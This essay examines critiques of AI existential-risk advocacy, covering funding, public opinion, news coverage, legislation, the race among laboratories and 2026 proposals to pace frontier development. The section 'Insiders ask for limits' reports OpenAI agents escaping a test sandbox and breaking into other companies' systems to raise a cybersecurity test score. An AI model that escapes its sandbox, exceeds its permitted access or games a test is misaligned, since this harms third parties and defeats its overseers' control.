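In Carrico's parody, a Professor Zed may be about to release a fog from an underground laboratory in the jungle that would kill a billion people. The narrator admits that the story is probably nonsense but argues that if there is even a 5 per cent chance that it is true, a billion dollars is a small price for an institute to stamp out the fog "and Other Arbitrary Awfulnesses". If the listener still hesitates, the narrator suggests that the fog might kill two billion people, or five billion, and explains, "I can ratchet up the death count interminably." Meanwhile, the money does not go to treatable diseases, renewable energy or a basic income.

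The underlying argument is that if the fog would kill *N* people and the grant lowers the chance of its release by *d*, the grant saves *N* × *d* lives on average. Utilitarian had supposed in another thread that $1,000 could save a child in a poor country, so a billion dollars could save a million children, and the institute has to do at least as well.

| Deaths the fundraiser claims | Cut in risk that would match a million children |
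|---|---|
| One billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Five billion | 0.02 percentage points |
| 10³⁰, the future lives in "Astronomical Waste" | 10⁻²² percentage points |

The fundraiser makes the institute's job easier by raising the death toll, without having learned anything about fog. In the last row, the job is so easy that nobody could tell whether the institute had done it. The same reasoning would support a grant against any other invented disaster, with no way to choose between them. Carrico's parody therefore defeats any appeal in which the only support for the probability is that it isn't zero, and the stakes are raised to make up for that.

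Carrico's parody works less well against a probability that is not tiny. Carrico gave the fog the singularitarians' own 5 per cent, which is funny because the number is obviously made up. But a real 5 per cent chance of a billion deaths would be terrifying. It would mean 50 million expected deaths, so an institute that removed only a fiftieth of that risk would match the million children without inflating the figures.

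Much therefore depends on how the risk estimate was obtained. In the surveys of extinction risk, people gave a median of 5 per cent when asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the first answer implies 400 million deaths on average and the second about 530. If the risk is 1 in 15 million, a billion dollars that removed all of it would cost nearly $2 million per life, and Carrico's preference for treatable diseases would be plainly right. If the risk is 5 per cent, he would need some other objection, such as that the money would not reduce it.

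In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", the philosopher Huw Price defended a more modest rule. He argued that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This sets a low bar for investigating a danger, whereas Zed's institute wanted a billion dollars before anyone had investigated. Price also asked why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them.

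The Nature editorial, like most later complaints, was less about arithmetic than about the concern that looking out for future dangers takes people away from dealing with present harms. Warnings about extinction might make the public care less about those harms, draw research money away from them, push them out of the news, or lead legislators to neglect them, and any one of these could happen without the others.

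Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the complaint into premises. In their version, talk of extinction raises investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and gets politicians to legislate for it. For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT, for instance, could explain both the rush of investment and the growing worry about extinction.

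They did allow for some conflict. A person concerned about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while a person concerned about catastrophe may think this achieves nothing. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so readers may want to check the reasoning themselves, and they can check most of the premises.

### What the public worries about

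The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

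Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and importance, so in the later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

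If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
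| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

As intended, the headlines made readers think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. But only one of the figures for immediate harms is negative, a drop of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Of the increases in concern about immediate harms, only the one in the first study remained significant after the correction.

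In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and also more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harm could mean the end of humanity. Perhaps many participants did not picture extinction very vividly, or took "impact" to mean effects on people they know.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the result and pointed out that Hoes had called the existential worry "sci-fi doom" on social media. Any bias she had was therefore against the people her finding helped. The post went too far in declaring the distraction claim simply untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to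 present ones.

Participants also saw only five headlines, so the experiments cannot show what several years of such coverage would do. The third study had no British participants, so it was not an exact repeat of the second. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas donors, editors and legislators have to choose among them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, reported that messages about existential risk had not produced lasting public engagement. They suggested that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. If warnings of extinction do not hold the public's attention, they are unlikely to be drawing much of it away from present harms.

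### Where the money goes

Carrico's original charge was about budgets, and these have grown enormously since the Singularity Institute ran on a few hundred thousand dollars a year. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, lists eleven funders of AI safety. Its estimates, which count some money twice, total roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

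These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) used a strict definition and started from only $220 million for 2025.

On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years for the Humanity AI programme. The money is for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) described the aim as reducing developers' control over the technology.

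Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about an eighteenth of the broad safety figure for 2026, or a little under half of the strict figure for 2025. Neither comparison is very fair, because Humanity AI is a single programme and the figures leave out university and government spending on AI ethics, as well as AI companies' spending on safety.

Whatever the size of the gap, one side took money from the other only if donors switched, and there is little sign that they did. The LessWrong version of *AI safety funder bulletin* says that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence has not yet brought in much money from recent converts. The foundations that support AI ethics have also become more generous since 2023. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million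 to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, more than twice its previous largest grant to the group.

If AI safety has displaced another cause, it is more likely to be global health than AI ethics. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. In 2025 it gave away roughly $1 billion, about 40 per cent of it to AI safety. In 2026 it expects to spend as much on AI safety as it spent on all causes in 2025. Without knowing what its other programmes will receive, we can't tell whether they have lost money or only grown more slowly. But Carrico listed treatable diseases first among the neglected alternatives, and his complaint fits this donor's choice better than it fits any rivalry between AI safety and AI ethics.

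The next large increase in AI safety funding may come from the AI companies themselves. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, funding for AI safety, strictly defined, rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, with all of the new money coming from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the fortunes of Anthropic's founders. The field could use only about $920 million of that well at first. Little of the new money would otherwise have gone to the companies' critics, but it would give the companies' owners considerable influence over what safety researchers study. The scenario depends on share prices that the companies may never reach.

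### What newspapers print

Many critics assume that extinction dominates the news about AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) checked this in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, using 42,853 English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify and summarise the negative effects of AI reported in each, which left 16,312 articles, and sorted the effects into six categories.

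Of the six categories of risk, societal risks were the most common. Existential risks ranked fifth, behind legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of only environmental ones. The period includes the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction came out.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers used a different list of risks to study news coverage in six countries and again found that journalists wrote most about social, economic and environmental effects. In the United States, outlets on the right wrote most about malicious use of AI, while those on the left wrote most about its social and environmental harms. Readers' impressions of which AI risks dominate the media may therefore depend on which outlets they follow.

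Allaham and his colleagues could collect only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the 27-country study, mainly because of paywalls and dead links, so they may have missed much of the most influential journalism. A count also gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a paragraph on page twelve. More importantly, a single total for almost three years cannot show whether present harms would have filled many more articles if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would follow coverage week by week through 2023 and see whether stories about discrimination or labour became rarer when stories about extinction became common.

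### What legislatures pass

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, makes the strongest version of the complaint about legislation. He argues that AI companies talk up future harm so that present harm looks small, and that this tactic is new. Tobacco companies, by contrast, defended themselves by asking for more research on the harm they were doing. His evidence is mostly about timing. European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, with its rules on discrimination and deepfakes, when executives began warning about the loss of civilisation in 2023. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. He adds that she later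 pushed to weaken much of the Act.

Swoboda and colleagues had used tobacco to argue the opposite. Industries under threat normally play down danger, they argued, so a company that frightens the public about its own product is taking a strange risk, because frightened people tend to want more regulation. Kayser-Bril agrees that the strategy is unusual but concludes that it is clever.

The AI Act only partly supports him. The final law of 2024 bans some practices, such as social scoring, and regulates software for hiring, lending and policing. During the negotiations, legislators added duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The debate of 2023 therefore coincided with extra rules, and the older ones survived. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. It cited the burden on business and the lack of finished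 technical standards, which are ordinary reasons for weakening a law.

American legislation has gone in both directions:

- **The White House.** President Biden's order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked all of it in January 2025.
- **California.** In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed a milder law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots, but vetoed limits on employers who use software to discipline or dismiss workers, which he considered too broad.
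- **Congress.** The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

The critics' best example is California in 2025, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic AI risk and, in the same season, vetoed a bill to protect workers. But in 2024 he had vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risk, partly for fear of burdening the state's AI companies. A general reluctance to restrict business would explain both vetoes.

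The federal bills of 2026 fit the complaint better. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Those measures would do little for someone wrongly rejected by hiring software. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, which might help some people AI harms today.

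None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so they don't weaken the protections states already provide. They might still use up time that Congress could have spent on a bill about discrimination. To show that, a critic would need to find such a bill and trace why it stalled. The long record of failed American privacy bills, many of them introduced before ChatGPT, suggests that Congress can neglect present harms for reasons other than talk of extinction.

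### Who sets the agenda

AI ethicists have a good answer to Hoes and Gilardi, which is that they were mainly complaining about who decides what governments discuss, not about what ordinary people worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, draws this distinction. It accepts that the experiments count against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but says they leave open how such talk affects institutions' agendas, funding, and the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

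Ministers can care about biased software but spend their time on other matters because the heads of AI laboratories have asked to meet them. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, most of the sessions on risk were about catastrophic dangers. Swoboda and colleagues thought this reasonable because an international meeting should deal with problems that no country can solve alone, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave litter to local councils. The comparison fits AI ethics less well, since a company in California can sell the same biased program in fifty countries, and the people who label its training data may live in another.

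Talk of extinction may also affect the kind of rule that governments choose. It seems natural to ask engineers for advice and accept their voluntary promises when the danger is a future machine that only a few of them understand, and to give applicants a right of appeal when the danger is a bank refusing them loans now. Von der Leyen's speech, which warned about extinction just before praising voluntary rules, is consistent with this, but one speech is weak evidence. The federal bills of 2026 suggest the opposite, since they include a power to block a model rather than relying on voluntary promises.

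Researchers could test the agenda-setting claim properly by comparing who testified at AI hearings, how officials divided their time, and how many advisory board seats civil rights groups held before and after March 2023. Until someone does, the claim remains plausible, particularly for international summits.

Some critics state the crowding-out claim in a form that cannot be tested. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the idea of existential risk works mainly as an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies, and that a financial bubble inflates the idea. The concentration is real, but many of those who fear extinction also complain about it, so the idea is not distracting them from it very well.

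### Carrico's list, nineteen years later

Carrico had offered malware, information warfare, automated weapons and surveillance as the sober alternative to worrying about superintelligence. Both communities have since taken up most of these concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received votes from 12.5 per cent of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems, a more typical AI safety concern, got 21.6 per cent. No risk came close to a majority, so no single fear seems to have dominated the experts' thinking.

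The overlap makes it harder to say which work distracts from which. A researcher who tests whether a model can break into a company's network is studying a harm that criminals could do this year, and is also measuring an ability that a machine would need in order to escape human control. Carrico would not have objected to the first purpose, but his remedies were political. He thought the first question was who would order the attack, and a laboratory can find out whether its model writes good malware without considering that question.

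## Who builds advanced AI and who gets a say

The charge of elitism is that a few people will settle the future for everyone else. In "Debating Singularitarians", his post of 29 October 2007, Carrico said what he expected to happen if anybody came close to building a superintelligence:

- **A race.** Singularitarians thought good builders had to finish before bad ones did. Carrico compared this to an arms race and considered it foolish.
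- **Resources.** Only corporations and the armed forces would have the money, the will and the permission to build such a machine.
- **State action.** If a private group like the Singularity Institute looked close to success, the authorities would shut its laboratory and jail its members. Carrico approved of this.

Treating these remarks as forecasts is a little generous, because he made them in passing in a long post and doubted that anyone would build the machine at all. But they are more specific than most of what people wrote that year, and they contradict Nick Tarleton's premise that a few skilled people could soon build AGI cheaply.

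### A small group with modest means

In 2000, the Singularity Institute announced that it "seriously intends to build a true general intelligence", as quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a partly satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Institute's best guess was that the machine would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding.

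In his 2006 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky explained why this approach appealed to him. He distinguished local strategies, which one group can carry out alone, from majoritarian ones, which need most people to cooperate. Raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

Nobody in the movement raised anything like that sum for the purpose. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010), Ben Goertzel was grateful to have nearly secured two years' pay for a handful of people, along with some help from graduate students at Xiamen University. When GiveWell interviewed the Singularity Institute in February 2011, Yudkowsky still hoped to make contacts who might one day form a team to build a Friendly AI. By October 2013 his plan was more flexible. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI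 strategy* (2013), he said that another project might do the work instead of his institute, provided its members had been far more worried from the start than any AI researchers he could then see.

The companies that now lead the field spend far more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists planned capital spending for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day, a rate at which Yudkowsky's hundred million would last a little over an hour. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but even a tenth of it would be far more than a charity could spend.

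The small-group premise failed mainly because its supporters underestimated how much computing power would matter. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a look back at the 2008 debate, thought Yudkowsky had greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with getting more resources. OpenAI's history supports this view. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 and added a profit-making company four years later because they expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff.

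Carrico has therefore been right about resources so far, although corporations did most of the building and the armed forces have mainly been customers. The premise that a small group could build advanced AI could still come true later. If the cost of matching a given model halved every year, a model that costs $100 million to match today would cost about $100,000 to match in ten years. A small group could then build what only a giant company can build today, so limits that apply to a few large companies may not be enough for long.

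### How the race began

Yudkowsky wanted a superhuman machine built quickly even before he had any rivals. In 1999 he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003, and gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He thought only a superhuman intelligence could prevent the war. Bostrom was calmer, but in 2002 he also favoured getting superintelligence early because he thought it would help with other dangers.

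By 2006, Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying had become that other people might build AI first. He wrote that someone had to get Friendly AI right on the first attempt, before anyone else built a machine to a lower standard. Carrico mocked this reasoning the following year. At least one reader of the rationalist forums later warned the Institute that its own project might start an arms race.

The movement may have contributed most to the AI race by introducing the entrepreneur Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a website that records connections between powerful people, they met at the Singularity Summit, the annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted with Thiel's money. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and talked to Thiel about chess, explaining how the best players exploit the difference between a bishop and a knight. Thiel later invested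 about $2.25 million in DeepMind, according to Business Insider. Hassabis had founded the company with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. The share register in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* shows that Thiel's Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, or 27 per cent, which was more than any one founder but less than the three combined. The founders always kept a majority on the board. Jaan Tallinn, who had been warning of an AI disaster, also invested. He said in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he joined in the later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent.

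Fear of Google was then one reason for founding the next laboratory. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop AI development, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December and promised to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of their own interests. Five years later, some of OpenAI's senior staff left to start Anthropic. Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. The founders of both laboratories had reached Yudkowsky's conclusion of 2006, and each new laboratory gave the others another competitor.

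Altman wrote in a February 2023 tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by interesting people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, and he may have exaggerated. DeepMind might have found another investor, and Google had its own reasons to study AI. Commercial competition would probably have led to a race eventually, but the singularitarians seem to have made it start sooner.

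Karnofsky and Tallinn anticipated competition between AI developers in their 2011 exchange. Tallinn imagined several groups that each owned a powerful prediction machine. He thought each group would be under enormous pressure to improve its machine, reduce the time it spent waiting for human instructions, and sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but worried more about the owners. He argued that a greedy owner would use the machine to design weapons and take over the world, and that no research on Friendliness would prevent this because the owner would ignore it. Carrico would have liked this objection, which came from a prospective funder who took the subject seriously.

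In June 2026 Hassabis, by then one of the most powerful people in the industry, told an audience at Stanford GSB (2026) that AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He feared a race to the bottom and wanted regulation that could keep up with it.

### The state steps in

Andrew Davis, a critic of corporate power, argued in *Whose Singularity* (2021) that the pursuit of general AI was helping to make corporations the highest authority over social life, beyond the reach of democratic government. In his view, executives want to escape death, and talk of the singularity hides the economic interests behind their work. He also asked who would get to live forever, and complained that people like Kurzweil and Thiel never answered.

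Davis defined the singularity as a merger of human minds with machines, so his argument applies much better to Kurzweil than to Yudkowsky. He also regarded general AI as distant and speculative. His worry about corporate power doesn't depend on that view, and would be more pressing if he was wrong about it. But events in 2026 suggest that a government can still quickly overrule an AI company.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable and Mythos. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users. The company therefore had to withdraw the models everywhere. Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its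 Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, his letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that the order had covered them. Both models were back on 1 July.

Officials said Amazon had found a national security threat in the models. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts disagreed and asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

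The legal basis was doubtful. According to Lawfare, the government had never before used export controls to govern access to an AI model. The rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review argued that it was a stretch to apply this to text that a model had not yet produced. The government could have relied on a category written for the numbers that make up a model, but the Trump administration had itself abolished that category in May 2025.

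Carrico's forecast of state action was partly right. The government moved against a private builder within days and without a new law. But it acted after the company had released its models, it was worried about security and foreign users, and it let the models return after 19 days. Nobody went to jail, and the authorities did not close the Singularity Institute, DeepMind or OpenAI while they were small. By the time the state took an interest, the builders were large companies with lawyers, investors and government customers.

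He had also welcomed the idea of a shutdown without saying who should order it or how. In 2026 a cabinet secretary ordered one by letter. President Trump had just signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and ruled out compulsory licensing. *The Fable Fiasco*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, objected that the Commerce Department had then imposed the approval process that the president's order disclaimed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the result a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only, and Axios thought it could spread to other laboratories. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme, so the public could see little of how the government was using its new influence over advanced AI.

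### Who speaks for safety?

The people who warn about advanced AI may be an elite too. In a 2023 Science article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson pointed out that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought purely technical research could not make AI safe, because safety also depends on the people and institutions that use it.

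In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described how effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk had merged into one network. They examined four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another. A student might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from people who already think it important, win a prize funded by the same donors, and then produce research or forecasts that persuade the next student.

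This describes well how a community can come to overrate its own evidence, but much of it also applies to ordinary academic fields, where senior researchers train the students, award the grants and review the papers. AI safety differs in how few people provide the money. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70 per cent of AI safety funding in 2025 and about 56 per cent in 2026. That share is falling, but it is still larger than Thiel's share of the Singularity Institute's income in 2010.

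Donors do not always shape the opinions of the people they fund. Thiel financed Yudkowsky's institute for years, but by 2025 he was naming Yudkowsky in lectures as an example of people who want to stop science. A large donor has more influence over which questions researchers are paid to study, and a dissenter inside the field may have no other source of funding.

The community's idea of danger has widened since Lazar and Nelson wrote. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which comes from the safety tradition, lists a takeover by "whoever controls superintelligence" among the main risks, alongside new weapons and the loss of a shared sense of what is true. Karnofsky worried about such a takeover in 2011, and Hibbard did in 2003. This worry makes who builds superintelligence a question for AI safety, although studying the concentration of power does not require anyone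 to share it.

### Insiders ask for limits

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said OpenAI had paused training its models because of the incident, and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

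A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask it to slow development yet. OpenAI backed them, saying in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world would at some point need to pace the most advanced work.

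A laboratory can slow down today, but it may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one laboratory.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory slows down | 3 | 1 |
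| This laboratory races | 4 | 2 |

Each side gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice, whatever the rival does. Only a government, or an agreement with real sanctions, could impose such a penalty.

The result depends on how dangerous the laboratory thinks the race is. If its leaders believe that even winning could end in disaster, and so score a win at 2.5 instead of 4, they would prefer to slow down as long as the rival did too. They would need only a reliable way to check. If executives are as frightened as some of them say, inspectors might do more good than fines. A third company that ignored the agreement would undermine either arrangement, which is why the signatories wanted international cooperation.

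In 2006 Yudkowsky called slowing down a dangerous technology a difficult "majoritarian" strategy, meaning one that needs most people to cooperate, and preferred to build the right machine first. Twenty years later, many people who had built advanced AI were asking to slow it down.

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two laboratories made more detailed proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause, but Anthropic would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the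 AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, with smaller experiments continuing in the meantime.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

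Such limits need a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities a model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without improving its predictions of text.

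Their disagreement was technical, but the choice of measure would determine who had to stop and when. Under OpenAI's proposal, the companies would agree on the measure among themselves. Carrico wanted scientists to explain such choices in ordinary language to the people who bear the risks, but few of those people could have understood this choice.

### Founders, trustees and rivals

Anthropic, whose head has asked for public control, disclosed who controls the company when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock. The seven founders have their own holding company, which holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They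 keep that vote even if they give away 80 per cent of their wealth, as each has pledged to do. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

There is a reasonable case for protecting the founders' judgement from investors. Ordinary shareholders might sue or replace managers who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. DeepMind's founders had a majority on their board but still sold the company to Google, the firm that others then felt they had to beat. Yet Anthropic's structure protects its founders' judgement from the public as effectively as from investors. That may be very valuable if their judgement is good, but voters and users can do little about it if it is bad.

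Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit. The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Requiring outside testers and resident evaluators might well protect the leaders, because a large company can afford them more easily than a start-up can. But the power to block training and the wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict the leaders most, because a company that is far behind would not have a much stronger model to delay.

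It fits an earlier draft better. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a provision the company promised to rewrite. Its public proposal six weeks later was noticeably stricter.

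Sacks did not consistently oppose government power. In June he had supported the order that took Anthropic's models off the market. His position favoured officials who could act by letter over a regulator with published rules, which companies and citizens can challenge more easily.

Suspicion of the laboratories' motives has some basis. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board recommending a course of action partly because it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison quoted the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Some others in the industry prefer to publish their models' weights, so that anyone can run and change them. In July 2026 many companies signed a letter supporting this. Anthropic did not sign. It denied wanting a ban but warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open weights let more people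 use a finished model, but they do not give the public a say in whether a company should build it, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

### What a public say would involve

"Democratic control" covers several decisions, and different people made each of them in 2026.

| Decision | Who made it in 2026 | What a public say would require |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a stronger model | The heads of a few companies | A regulator that can refuse, using published tests |
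| Whether people may use it | The companies, and the Commerce Department | Reasons in writing, and a right to appeal |
| Whether armies and police may use it | The companies and the Pentagon, in contracts | Laws or treaties that apply to every supplier |
| Who gets the profits | Founders and investors | Taxes, a public share, or a basic income |

The bills that members of Congress had proposed by December dealt mainly with the first two rows, as Hibbard's licences and inspectors would have. Hughes had wanted governments to take charge of the whole subject. These measures would give ordinary people officials they could remove and decisions they could read, but not a direct vote on a training run, and it is hard to see how anyone could organise such a vote.

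The public also needs information about advanced AI to have a say in how it is built. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic each had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Legislators who know only the models on sale will always be debating the previous generation. Evaluators inside the laboratories could keep them better informed, but only if the evaluators report to someone outside and can publish at least some of their findings.

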